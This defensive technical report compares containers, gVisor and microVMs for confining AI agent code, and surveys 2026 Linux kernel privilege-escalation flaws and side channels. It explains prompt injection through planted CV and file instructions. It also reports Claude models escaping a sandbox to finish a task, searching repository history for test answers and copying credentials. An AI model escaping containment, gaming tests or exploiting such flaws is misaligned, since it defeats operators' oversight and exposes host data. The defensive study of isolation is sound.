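# Limits of sandboxing agent code: kernel zero-days and CPU side channels

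## What does a sandbox for agent code share with the machine it runs on?

A sandbox confines a program so that an error or attack inside it does little damage outside. Web browsers and cloud services have long used sandboxes to run code from strangers, and operators now put them around AI agents too. In an AI agent, a language model picks an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action. Much of a coding agent's work is writing and running small programs.

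Code inside a sandbox still needs a processor and memory, and usually some files and a network connection, all of which the host (the machine running the sandbox) has to supply. Containers, application kernels and virtual machines provide these resources in different ways, so they differ in how much of the host the code can reach.

### Why agent code needs confining

An agent composes its commands as it works, partly from what it reads, whereas developers of ordinary server software specify its behaviour in advance and can test it before release. Anthropic's guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, *Securely deploying AI agents*, gives the example of a code repository whose README file contains unusual instructions, which the agent may work into its actions without the operator expecting it. Operators cannot forbid arbitrary code, because the agent's purpose is to run it. The UK's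 AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, met the same difficulty in its own test environments. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* says the institute can hardly predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be with them, or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it.

Some of the code may come from an attacker. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them as if its operator had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. He attributes the weakness to the fact that models predict the next token (a fragment of text) from everything in the prompt and enforce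 no boundary between instructions and data. He doubts that anyone will ever remove the risk completely, and advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what the whole system can do.

Harmful code can also come from the model itself or from the person using it. Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post, *How we contain Claude across products*, reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, with no attacker involved. In an internal exercise, a researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to copy out cloud credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Requiring human approval for each step gives limited protection, since users approved about 93% of requests. These are Anthropic's figures about its own products, though they are unfavorable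 to the company.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) separates what a model decides from what reaches the operating system. A perfectly aligned model can still run a dangerous command if nothing limits the commands it can run. An attacker who has taken control of a model gains nothing if the layer below it blocks the action. A sandbox is part of that lower layer, and it has to work regardless of who or what wrote the code.

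Agents also tend to have broad permissions inside the sandbox, because they install packages and start services. Docker's sandbox for coding agents lets the agent use root (administrator) privileges within its virtual machine. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the isolation comes from the virtual machine's outer boundary, not from the account permissions inside it.

### How a program reaches the kernel

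Suppose an agent writes a short Python script that opens a file, `results.csv`, and sends one packet of data to a server. The script relies on the operating system's kernel for both.

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory and devices and keeps programs apart. The processor supports it with at least two privilege levels. The script runs in user mode, where the processor blocks instructions that would access devices or other programs' memory. The kernel runs in kernel mode, where those limits do not apply. To open the file, the script makes a system call. It puts its request in a standard format and executes a special instruction, which switches the processor to kernel mode and enters the kernel at a fixed point. The kernel looks up the file name, checks whether the script may read the file, and returns a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the open file.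 The script makes another call to copy the contents, often from the page cache, where the kernel keeps recently read file data. To send the packet, the kernel adds network headers to the data and passes it to the network card's driver.

The kernel rarely refuses requests from the root account, but a program running as root still runs in user mode and has to make those requests through system calls.

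Each of these requests causes privileged code to run on input that the script chose. A sandbox's attack surface is all the privileged code that an attacker inside it can trigger this way. According to *Security Model*, the design document for Google's gVisor sandbox, the most common exploits use flaws in how a kernel or hypervisor handles system calls and traps. A trap is an event, such as a memory fault, that makes the processor hand control to privileged code.

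### Containers

A container is a group of ordinary programs running on the host's kernel, which gives them a restricted view of the machine. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Amazon Web Services, lists the Linux features used to build containers. Namespaces give the group its own process numbers, user numbers and network interfaces. Control groups (cgroups) cap its processor time and memory, and seccomp-bpf restricts which system calls it can make.

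Inside a container, the script's request to open `results.csv` goes straight to the host's kernel. The kernel looks for the name only among the container's own files, so the script cannot reach the host's password file. But the same lookup code serves the host and every other container on it, and the packet also passes through the host's network code. gVisor's developers describe such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". An operator can reduce the exposure by blocking more system calls, but this breaks programs that need them, and it is hard to know beforehand which calls an agent will need.

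Lighter tools don't use a container. Claude Code uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS to restrict which files and network addresses a command can reach on a user's own computer. As with containers, the host's kernel handles every system call.

### Application kernels

An application kernel is a program that runs in user mode on the host and acts as the kernel for the code it confines. gVisor's application kernel, the Sentry, reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. The Sentry intercepts the script's system calls and handles them itself. For example, when the script requests its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without calling the host.

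Reading the file takes more steps because, in the strict configuration, the Sentry cannot open host files. It sends a request to the Gofer, a companion process with slightly more privilege, which opens `results.csv` and returns a descriptor. The Sentry then makes a read call to the host's kernel. The script's request therefore leads to a system call on the host, but the Sentry composes the call's arguments. To send the packet, the Sentry's own network code builds the headers and writes the result to a virtual ethernet device, and the host's kernel forwards it from there. Beyond files and packets, gVisor allows the Sentry only a minimal set of host calls, for tasks such as timers and synchronisation. Operators can loosen these restrictions by enabling direct file access or host networking.

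gVisor's developers conclude that an attacker who wants to break out would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. That is a claim about attacks that travel through system calls, and it depends on the operator leaving the strict settings in place.

### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine, or guest, gives the confined code its own complete kernel, running on what appears to be a complete computer. The hypervisor is the privileged software that runs guests using the processor's virtualisation features. In Linux, the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. The processor gives the guest's kernel kernel privilege over only the guest's own memory. When the guest attempts something the processor cannot complete within those limits, such as addressing a device, a "VM exit" occurs and the hypervisor takes over.

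The virtual machine monitor (VMM), an ordinary program on the host, handles much of the remaining work, setting up the guest and emulating its devices. QEMU is a general-purpose VMM. Amazon's Firecracker runs microVMs, which are virtual machines with very few emulated devices: a disk, a network card, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. In 2020 Agache and colleagues reported that a Firecracker microVM started running application code in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MB of memory overhead, which made it practical to give every small task its own virtual machine.

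In a microVM, the guest's kernel handles the script's system call. It works out which blocks of its virtual disk hold `results.csv` and passes a request through virtio, a standard interface for emulated devices. Firecracker receives the request and has the host's kernel read the matching part of a disk-image file. If the guest's kernel already has the data in its page cache, the host does nothing. The packet goes from the guest's network code through virtio to a virtual network interface on the host, and the host's kernel forwards it. Agache and colleagues gave the guest a disk instead of direct access to host files for security, because file systems are large and complex, and a disk interface keeps much of that host code out of the guest's reach.

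An agent with root in the guest can take control of the guest's kernel and bypass any restriction that kernel enforces. Anthropic's desktop product Cowork originally ran the agent in a full virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. According to Anthropic, two of them sit outside the guest's kernel and would still work if the agent became root.

All three designs use the host's processor, memory chips and scheduler (the part of the kernel that decides which program runs when). The table lists what else they share with the host, based on Agache and colleagues and on gVisor's *Resource Model*.

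| Sandbox | Kernel that answers the script | Host software within reach | Data and devices in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | Every system call that the filter admits | File systems, page cache, network card |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Gofer and the Sentry's permitted host calls | Memory pages of host files, which several sandboxes may map at once; packets in transit |
| Virtual machine or microVM | The guest's own | KVM, the VMM and the host functions that they use | Storage behind the virtual disk, virtual network interface |

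Virtual machines are not necessarily the safest option in the table. gVisor's developers call them the gold standard of isolation, but also warn in the project's security model against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer in itself, because the code that emulates a device can be more complex than a simple system call. Anthropic gives gVisor and virtual machines the same grade, "excellent" with correct setup, and makes the same point about hypervisors and device emulation. These are engineers' judgements, not measurements of the attack surface.

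### What operators share on purpose

A sandbox shares some things with the host because the agent would be of little use without them. In direct-mount mode, Docker's sandbox lets the agent write to the user's working directory on the host, and the agent's changes appear there at once. The changed files can include Git hooks, small programs that Git runs on the host at the next commit. The sandbox can also write to the host's clipboard, and by default any process in it can use the user's SSH agent, the program that holds login keys, to sign data. Docker advises users to review the agent's changes as they would a stranger's contribution.

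A permitted network address is a shared resource too. Anthropic allowed Cowork's virtual machine to contact the company's own servers because the product needs that access. An outside party disclosed a case in which instructions hidden in a user's file led Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers, without any breach of the virtual machine. UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes: the tools a model may use, the protection of the host, and the network. Kernel and processor flaws belong to the host axis, so fixing all of them would not have prevented this upload, which used a permitted network connection.

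### The flaws and the harms

A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker learns of before a fix exists. An n-day is a flaw that is already public, and it threatens machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix.

A local privilege escalation lets an ordinary program gain full control of the kernel it runs on. gVisor's documentation gives the example of Dirty COW, a Linux flaw in which the kernel mishandled several threads touching a fresh page of memory at once and gave a program control of a page that belonged to the system. A container shares the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits such a flaw there controls the host's kernel. In a virtual machine, the attacker controls only the guest's kernel and still needs a guest-to-host escape, a flaw that lets code in the guest run code on the host or read the host's memory.

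A side channel is a way to infer data from timing or other physical effects of shared hardware, without permission to read it.

An attacker can do three kinds of harm by these means. The worst is taking control of the host and everything it runs. The second is reading data that belongs to the host or to other workloads, without controlling anything. The third is crashing the host or exhausting its resources, which on one of Amazon's servers would stop hundreds or thousands of microVMs at once. A sandbox can prevent one of these harms and still permit another. For instance, a side channel discloses data without giving the attacker control of the host.

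Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) announced kvmCTF, a programme that pays researchers for using a zero-day in KVM to attack a host from inside a guest. A full escape earns $250,000, the ability to read any memory address $50,000, and a crash or other denial of service $20,000. This ranking reflects the interests of a cloud company. An operator whose host holds other customers' secrets might well consider a memory read much closer in severity to a full escape.

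### Two assumptions

Every sandbox described here depends on the privileged code beneath it having no flaw that the confined code can exploit. For a container, that privileged code is the parts of the host kernel that the system call filter leaves open. For gVisor, it is the Sentry and the host calls behind it, and for a virtual machine, it is the hypervisor, the VMM and the host functions they use. Filtering system calls doesn't remove all the risk, because some privileged code runs without a system call. gVisor's documentation cites the POPSS flaw, which an attacker could exploit with native instructions, without any particular system call or file access. The Xen hypervisor had a similar vulnerability.

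The other assumption is that the hardware keeps programs apart when the software does. Two guests with different kernels may still run on the same processor and share its caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. gVisor intercepts a confined program's system calls and page faults but otherwise lets it use the processor freely, much as a virtual machine would. gVisor's developers rely on the host's kernel and the hardware to defend against side channels. Agache and colleagues judged in 2020 that no single layer could stop all side-channel attacks on the processors of the time. Even if the Python script opened no files and sent no packets, and so never used the Gofer or virtio, it would still share hardware with other programs.

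## How much attack surface does hardware virtualisation remove?

Developers who run agents in virtual machines usually expect a hardware boundary with little code behind it to be the safest kind. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in microVMs, uses Firecracker on the grounds that it offers the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. Part of that claim follows from how processors work. A guest has its own kernel, so it loses direct access to the several hundred calls that a container can make to the host. However, it can attack the hypervisor and the VMM's emulated devices. Whether the guest is safer overall depends on how much of that code there is and how many flaws it has, and researchers have measured the amount of code far better than the number of flaws.

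### One system call in three sandboxes

An agent's script often starts a second program and reads its output through a pipe, a buffer in the kernel that carries bytes from one program to another. The script reads from the pipe with the `read` system call. If the pipe is empty, the kernel suspends the script until data arrives.

In a container, the host's kernel does all of this. The script's arguments go straight into the host's pipe code, and the host's scheduler suspends the script. The main obstacle for an attacker is seccomp, a kernel feature that runs a small filter program at the start of each system call. The filter checks the call's number and the raw values of its arguments, then allows the call, refuses it, kills the calling program or passes the call elsewhere for handling. It cannot inspect data that an argument points to. An operator also cannot sensibly block `read`, because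 nearly every program needs it. Agache and colleagues cite measurements showing that a trivial Linux program needs 15 distinct system calls, while a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needs 224, plus 52 distinct operations of `ioctl`, a catch-all call that sends commands to devices.

gVisor uses seccomp differently. On its default platform, Systrap, a seccomp filter stops the script's call at the entrance to the host's kernel, which hands control to the Sentry. The Sentry has its own pipe code and its own buffer. If it has to wait for data, it may call the host's `futex`, which puts a thread to sleep until another thread wakes it. gVisor's developers use this example to show that the two sets of calls do not match one to one. The script asked for `read`, and the host received `futex` or nothing at all. gVisor can also intercept calls with KVM, and its developers caution that the two platforms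 differ in security because they rely on different parts of the host's kernel.

In a microVM, the guest's kernel runs ordinary Linux pipe code. The processor switches between user mode and kernel mode inside the guest without running any host software. If the script has to wait, the guest's scheduler picks another program. The guest's kernel executes a halt instruction only when it has nothing left to run, and that instruction returns the processor to the host. The host can detect that a virtual processor is idle, but it never handles the `read`.

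### Second-stage page tables and VM exits

On an ordinary machine, programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using a page table that maps memory in small blocks called pages. The kernel writes the page tables, and any code that can write them can reach all of memory. A guest's kernel has kernel privilege and writes its own page tables, so it could read the host's memory unless something else prevented it.

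Processors with virtualisation features also apply a second-stage page table, which Intel calls Extended Page Tables (EPT) and AMD calls Nested Page Tables (NPT). The guest's own table translates a virtual address into what the guest's kernel treats as a physical one. The processor then looks up that result in the second-stage table to find the real location in memory. Only the hypervisor can write the second-stage table. A hostile guest kernel can put any address in its own table, but the access fails if the hypervisor has made no matching entry in the second-stage table.

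The double lookup takes time. With four levels in each table, an ordinary translation needs up to four memory reads. In a guest, the processor must first translate the location of each of the guest's four table entries, at four reads apiece, before reading the entry itself. Translating the final address takes another four reads, for a total of 4 × (4 + 1) + 4 = 24. Processors cache recent translations, so most memory accesses avoid these reads.

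An access that fails the second lookup causes a VM exit. The processor stops the guest, saves its state, records the reason and jumps to the hypervisor's handler. Halting, certain instructions that query or change processor features, and interrupts from the host's hardware also cause exits. gVisor's developers describe the VM exit as the only way out of a virtual machine. A system call doesn't cause a VM exit, because it only moves between two privilege levels within the guest.

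KVM handles some exits itself. When the guest touches a page for the first time, KVM finds free memory, adds an entry to the second-stage table and resumes the guest. KVM can also emulate a few devices inside the host's kernel, such as the interrupt controller, which delivers devices' signals to the processor. The VMM emulates the other devices. Firecracker runs a virtual processor by making an `ioctl` call to KVM, which returns when KVM can't handle an exit itself, such as a write by the guest to a control register of its virtual disk. Firecracker works out how a real disk would respond, then makes the call again.

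An attacker with root in the guest can trigger these exits at will, with values they choose. The attack surface therefore consists of KVM's exit handlers, the devices emulated in KVM and the VMM, and the host functions they call. Some operators enlarge it by enabling vhost, which speeds up networking by moving the handling of a guest's packets from the VMM into the host's kernel. gVisor's developers warn about complex device emulation and give vhost and the interrupt controller as examples.

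### Firecracker and its jailer

Most earlier projects that ran containers inside virtual machines used QEMU as the VMM. QEMU emulates more than 40 devices in over 1.4 million lines of code, and can need up to 270 distinct host system calls. Agache and colleagues kept KVM but replaced QEMU. They started from crosvm, Google's VMM for Chrome OS, and mostly removed code, including the USB and graphics drivers and support for sharing host files. Their VMM has no BIOS and could not boot Windows without significant changes. It has about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. The keyboard controller takes fewer than 50 lines, the serial port about 250 and the virtual disk about 1,400.

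Firecracker's 50,000 lines are 96% fewer than QEMU's, but KVM's 120,000 lines remain with either VMM. Counting KVM and the VMM together, the code shrinks by 89%, from about 1.52 million lines to 170,000. These totals leave out the parts of the host's kernel that Firecracker uses for disk access, networking, memory and scheduling. Agache and colleagues reused those parts because a good scheduler can take decades to get right and because Amazon's operators already knew Linux's tools. They accept that this enlarges Firecracker's trusted computing base, the code that has to work correctly for the isolation to hold. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), a study that measures isolation through the kernel locks workloads share, groups Firecracker with gVisor and containers as platforms that rely on the host's operating system.

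Firecracker itself is also sandboxed in case it has a bug. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, and a wrapper called the jailer confines that process before the guest boots. The jailer gives the process a file system containing only the Firecracker program, a network device file, cgroup controls and whatever that guest needs, such as its disk image. It also puts the process in separate namespaces, drops its privileges and applies a seccomp filter. In 2020 the filter permitted 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 `ioctl` operations, 22 of them for KVM.

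Unlike an operator filtering an agent's container, Firecracker's developers know which system calls the program will make, so they can make the filter this narrow. The agent inside the microVM can still use every system call the guest's kernel offers without widening the filter on the host. An attacker who took over a properly jailed Firecracker process would control an unprivileged program limited to a few dozen system calls. To control the machine, they would still need a flaw in the host's kernel or in something else the process can reach.

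### Five sandboxes on one server

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measures these differences in five sandbox products, installed with default settings on one physical server running Linux 6.8. Three use microVMs: e2b runs Firecracker, microsandbox runs libkrun, and arrakis runs Cloud Hypervisor, a Rust VMM that shares much of its code with Firecracker. The other two are gVisor and Daytona, which creates containers with runc, as Docker does. The study considers an operator who runs hostile code on its own machine, and excludes side channels and servers shared between customers.

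The researchers ran the `echo` command 100 times as a light load, and started Python and loaded the data-analysis libraries pandas and NumPy 100 times as a heavy one. During each load, they used strace, a tool that logs system calls, to record which calls the VMM, the Sentry or the container's process made to the host. They then read the seccomp filters to find every call each program could make.

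From inside each sandbox, they also tried 14 operations, each associated with a family of past exploits. Nine were system calls, three were attempts to open device files, and two were attempts to write to sensitive kernel files. They counted an operation as reachable if a kernel passed it to the code that handles it.

| Product | Sandbox | Distinct host calls, light load | Distinct host calls, heavy load | Calls permitted by the filter | Operations reachable, of 14 |
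|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | Firecracker microVM | 13 | 13 | 55 | 7 |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor microVM | 5 | 8 | Filter present, number unknown | 12 |
| microsandbox | libkrun microVM | 22 | 25 | No filter | 11 |
| gVisor | Application kernel | 33 | 41 | 84 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 57 | 62 | No filter | 11 |

The host calls fit the mechanism described above. Loading large Python libraries means reading many files, but Firecracker made the same 13 kinds of call as it did for `echo`, and its total rose only from 15,652 to 16,658, because the guest's kernel handled the rest of the work. gVisor's total rose from about 75,000 to 1.3 million, partly because the Sentry passes many operations to the host that a guest's kernel would complete from its own cache. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn against treating the totals as a security result, since strace on the host cannot record calls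 that stay inside a guest.

strace has another blind spot, and this one flatters the microVMs. When a guest causes a VM exit, KVM's handler runs inside the host's kernel. The log shows at most an `ioctl` call from the VMM, and if KVM resolves the exit alone, no new call appears. KVM's 120,000 lines are directly exposed to the guest but barely register in the count. The figure of five for arrakis may also be too flattering. Cloud Hypervisor's disk code can use io_uring, a Linux interface through which a program queues requests in shared memory, so several kinds of operation can hide behind a single kind of call.

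### What the filter sizes mean

Firecracker's limit of 55 system calls and the Sentry's limit of 84 restrict what an attacker could do after taking over either program. Until then, the confined code can only trigger calls that the program already makes, with arguments that the program constructs. A container's filter applies directly to the agent's code, so an attacker can use every permitted call from the start. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count 361 calls that Docker's default filter permits unconditionally, more than six times as many as Firecracker's filter allows.

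Having a filter at all matters more than the difference between 55 and 84 calls. microsandbox puts no filter on libkrun, so an attacker who took over that VMM could try any system call on the host kernel. Checking only a VMM's main thread can miss a filter. An earlier version of the measurements misclassified Cloud Hypervisor this way, because its main thread has no filter but its other 32 threads do.

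A product built on Firecracker does not necessarily keep all of its confinement. In e2b's default installation, the researchers found the Firecracker process running as root on the host with all of root's capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides the administrator's authority. The seccomp filter was still active, but Agache and colleagues' design also dropped root's privileges so that a compromised Firecracker process would have little authority of its own.

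gVisor's figure needs a similar qualification. According to Edera, which sells a competing product, current versions of gVisor use direct file access by default, so the Sentry makes more of the file calls itself. Since Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested default settings, their 84 calls probably describe this looser arrangement and not the strict one.

### Whose kernel did the tests reach?

On the 14 operations, arrakis, a microVM, scores worse than Daytona, a container that runs on the host's kernel with no filter. The scores concern different kernels, so they don't show that arrakis is more exposed. For example, `bpf`, a call that loads small programs into a kernel, reaches the host's kernel in Daytona but the guest's kernel in arrakis. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the guest's kernel would control a guest that arrakis is already designed to treat as hostile.

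Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute e2b's lower score to Firecracker's strict filter. But the filter applies only to Firecracker's own calls to the host, so it doesn't explain a lower score for calls made inside the guest. The guest's kernel options and user permissions are a more likely cause. e2b's image gives ordinary users access to fewer device files than the other two microVM products do. gVisor's score is more informative about the host, because the Sentry does not implement io_uring or `userfaultfd`, another call on the list, and returns an error without passing the request on.

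A test of device commands has the same problem. The researchers sent ten standard `ioctl` commands to device files in each sandbox. The microVMs recognised nine, while gVisor and Daytona recognised three. They concluded that a hostile guest can reach the host's drivers. But a device file in a microVM normally leads to a driver in the guest's kernel, which operates virtual hardware. It leads to the host's driver only if someone has deliberately connected a host device to the guest.

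One of the 14 results for arrakis concerns the host. An ordinary program in the guest could open `/dev/kvm`, the file through which programs use KVM, and three read-only queries returned real answers. This means the product offers nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. When a guest does this, its virtualisation instructions cause exits, and the host's KVM has to emulate the features they use. The host's attack surface then includes code that a guest without nested virtualisation cannot reach. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not create a virtual machine inside the guest.

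The Daytona results also overstate the gap between containers and microVMs in general, because Daytona starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the default seccomp filter. An ordinary Docker container keeps that filter, which would probably have blocked some of the 14 operations.

The study is a preprint from two small firms and relies on a single server. The researchers published their code and the exact versions they tested, so others can repeat the measurements. They ran no exploits, and they state that reaching a piece of kernel code is different from exploiting it. An exploit's success also depends on the kernel's version and any other protections in place. The host-call counts and filter sizes are useful descriptions of these products in May 2026, but the reachability scores are much weaker evidence, especially for comparing a microVM with anything else.

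### Why counting interfaces cannot show that they are sound

Interface counts don't measure how likely each interface is to contain an exploitable flaw. Removing interfaces helps, but a few remaining ones that are more likely to be flawed can cancel much of the gain. If a sandbox exposes *n* interfaces, and each independently has a probability *p* of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, an invented figure, the chance is 97% for 361 interfaces, 42% for 55 and 12% for 13. If *p* is 5% for the 13, their chance rises to 49%, which is higher than for the 55 at 1%.

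The study measured *n*, but nobody knows *p*, which must differ greatly from one interface to another. For example, `getpid`, which returns a program's process number, and `ioctl`, through which Firecracker operates KVM, each count as one system call. One way to get closer to *p* is to record which kernel code runs behind the calls. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) took this approach with Firecracker and gVisor.

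The remaining host calls may have fewer bugs than average. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, and in their experience a VMM mostly uses that code. Busy servers run it constantly, so its bugs tend to be found early. The argument is weaker for the rest of the attack surface, because device emulation is specific to each VMM and KVM has handlers for events that well-behaved guests rarely cause but a hostile guest can trigger at will.

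Firecracker's recent record shows that a narrow seccomp filter is weak evidence that the code behind it is secure. Firecracker had the smallest measured filter of the five, yet its developers published two flaws in 2026 that crossed the boundary to the host, one in a virtual device and one in the jailer. gVisor had no published escape in the two years that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined. At one point they place Firecracker's flaws in the kernel code that its filter still permits, but this contradicts their summary of the device flaw, which describes an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker's own memory. A seccomp filter can't prevent such an error and can only restrict what the attacker does next.

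The flawed device code was part of Firecracker's support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices to a computer. The 2020 version did not support PCI. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that Firecracker now has about 85,000 lines of code and a filter that allows 55 system calls, compared with 50,000 lines and 24 calls in 2020. The counting methods may differ, but an operator who relies on the 2020 description will underestimate the size of the current program.

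Counts of published flaws are also imperfect, because they depend on how hard people have looked. libkrun had no published flaws in the same two years, but it also had no public fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program many malformed inputs to make it fail. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave libkrun unranked on this measure, because zero could mean that the code is sound, that nobody has searched it, or that its developers fixed flaws without announcing them.

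Fuzzing tests the code behind an interface. gVisor and the Linux kernel are fuzzed continuously, and the results are public. Firecracker's public repository contains no fuzzer, although Amazon may well run one privately. Cloud Hypervisor's repository has 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the virtual disk, but the project's automated checks compile them without running them. An auditor from the Qubes OS project found a serious flaw in the virtual disk code by hand, and Cloud Hypervisor's developers disclosed it in May 2026.

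## Which kernel flaws defeat a sandbox that shares the host's kernel?

A local privilege escalation in the host's kernel can give code in a container control of the host. Whether a flaw works from inside a container depends on what the attacker needs to reach the faulty code. An attacker can reach some flaws with only a system call that every container may make, but reaching others requires a capability, and default containers lack most of the dangerous capabilities.

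Outside a container, an ordinary user can often get capabilities by creating a user namespace, in which Linux treats that user as root. These capabilities apply only to what belongs to the new namespace, such as its own network interfaces and firewall rules. But the kernel uses the same code to manage these rules and the host's, so a user with no authority over the machine can make the kernel run a lot of complicated networking code. Several of the flaws published in 2026 depend on this.

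### Memory used after it is freed

The kernel allocates memory for short-lived records and later frees it. In a use-after-free bug, it frees a record while another part of the kernel still has the record's address. New data may then occupy that memory, and the code with the old address treats the new data as the old record. An attacker who can influence the new data may be able to take control of the kernel.

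CVE-2026-23111 is a use-after-free in nf_tables, Linux's packet filter. nf_tables groups its rules into chains and counts the references to each chain so that it frees a chain only when nothing refers to it. If a change to the rules fails halfway, the kernel has to restore any references it had dropped. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23111* (2026), the restoring code for one type of entry had an inverted check, so it skipped the entries that needed restoring and processed the others. The fix deleted one exclamation mark ("not" in C) from the check. Before the fix, the count came out too low, and the kernel could free a chain that was still in use.

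Red Hat rated the flaw "moderate". The patch appeared on 5 February, and Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-23111* dates the first public exploit that gains root to 16 April. Red Hat had shipped a fix for its main version 9 ten days earlier, but customers on its extended-support versions 9.4 and 10.0 got one at least a week after the exploit came out.

### Access outside a buffer

In an out-of-bounds access, the kernel reads or writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. CVE-2026-72018 is an error of this kind in SMC-D, a networking method that lets virtual machines on IBM mainframes exchange data through shared memory. The mainframe's hardware rejects a write past the end of a shared buffer. Recent Linux kernels include a software version of this hardware that runs on ordinary computers. OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, explains that the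 software version copied data without this check. The fix compares the position and size of each write with the buffer's length before copying.

Few people had reviewed this code, because until recently it could not run on an ordinary server. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that XBOW, which sells automated security testing, found the flaw with an AI system and turned a 16-byte write into root access.

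### Race conditions

The same SMC-D code contained a race condition (CVE-2026-74513), an error that appears only when two parts of a program act in an unlucky order. MITRE's *CVE-2026-74513* (2026) describes three functions that looked up a buffer's record while holding a lock, released the lock, and only then updated the record's reference count. Another processor could free the record after the lock was released but before the count was updated, causing a use-after-free. The repaired attach function takes its reference before it releases the lock, according to Red Hat (2026).

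Such gaps are usually so short that attackers struggle to hit them. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes an exception, CVE-2025-38617, in the packet sockets that network-monitoring tools use to read raw traffic. Its gap was predictable and could last long enough for a reliable attack. The flaw affected kernels from 2.6.12 (2005) to 6.15 (2025).

### Writes to cached files

If the kernel writes by mistake to a file's copy in the page cache, every program that reads the file gets the altered contents. An attacker would usually alter a setuid program, which runs with its owner's privileges (often root's) no matter who starts it.

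The security company Theori disclosed the best-known flaw of this kind, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), on 29 April 2026. It lies in AF_ALG, an interface through which programs use the kernel's encryption code. For one type of encryption, the kernel wrote its output into the memory that held the input, which could be a cached page of a file the program was only allowed to read. According to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, an ordinary user could reliably change four chosen bytes in the cached copy of any file they could read, without relying on a race condition. The kernel never marked the page as changed, so it never wrote the change to disk, and tools that check files on disk found nothing wrong. The fix gives the output its own memory again.

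CERT/CC dates the Copy Fail flaw to kernel 4.17, while the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) dates it to 4.14. Both give the year as 2017, which fits only 4.14, so operators should assume that version is affected too.

Dirty Frag, which became public on 7 May, consists of two similar flaws in networking code. Canonical's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* (2026) places one in ESP, which encrypts traffic for virtual private networks, and the other in RxRPC, which serves a distributed file system. In the ESP flaw, the kernel decrypted a packet in place even when part of it was a cached file page. Administrators who had disabled Copy Fail's module were still exposed and had to disable both the ESP and RxRPC modules as well, because each flaw worked without the other.

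Linux flags shared pages inside a packet so that networking code will not write to them. In Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), the kernel lost this flag when it merged two packet buffers (Tenable, *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)*), and later code treated a file's page as private memory. Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Dirty Frag, says the patch for its ESP flaw "accidentally activated" Fragnesia (Help Net Security, *Fragnesia*). The announcement by Fragnesia's discoverers, which James (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, gives the same workaround as for Dirty Frag. Operators who had disabled the ESP modules were therefore already protected, but those who had only installed the Dirty Frag patch were not.

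### Errors in the eBPF verifier

eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter packets or measure performance. These programs run in kernel mode, so a checker called the verifier first analyses each one and rejects it if it might touch memory it shouldn't. If the verifier miscalculates the range of values a variable can hold, it may approve a program that reads or writes anywhere. Paul (2020), in *CVE-2020-8835*, describes how he used such an error to go from an ordinary account to root at the Pwn2Own hacking contest, where it won him $30,000.

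### What default container settings block

The table shows what an attacker needs for each flaw, and whether a Docker container with default settings on an unpatched host would allow it.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Default Docker container |
|---|---|---|
| nf_tables, CVE-2026-23111 | A new user namespace | Blocked by seccomp |
| SMC-D, CVE-2026-72018 | CAP_NET_ADMIN (network administration) over the whole system | Blocked, capability missing |
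| Packet sockets, CVE-2025-38617 | CAP_NET_RAW (raw network access) | Code within reach, capability granted |
| Copy Fail | An AF_ALG socket | Exposed before Docker Engine 29.4.3 |
| Dirty Frag, ESP | A new user namespace | Blocked by seccomp |
| Dirty Frag, RxRPC | An ordinary account | Unclear |
| Fragnesia | A new user namespace | Blocked by seccomp |
| eBPF verifier, CVE-2020-8835 | The `bpf` system call | Blocked by seccomp |

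One rule in Docker's default seccomp profile blocks most of the blocked entries. It stops a container from creating namespaces, so the code inside cannot gain the capabilities that nf_tables and ESP require. An operator loses this protection by turning the profile off or starting the container in privileged mode. Some containers receive CAP_NET_ADMIN because they configure networks, and that capability is enough to expose the SMC-D flaw.

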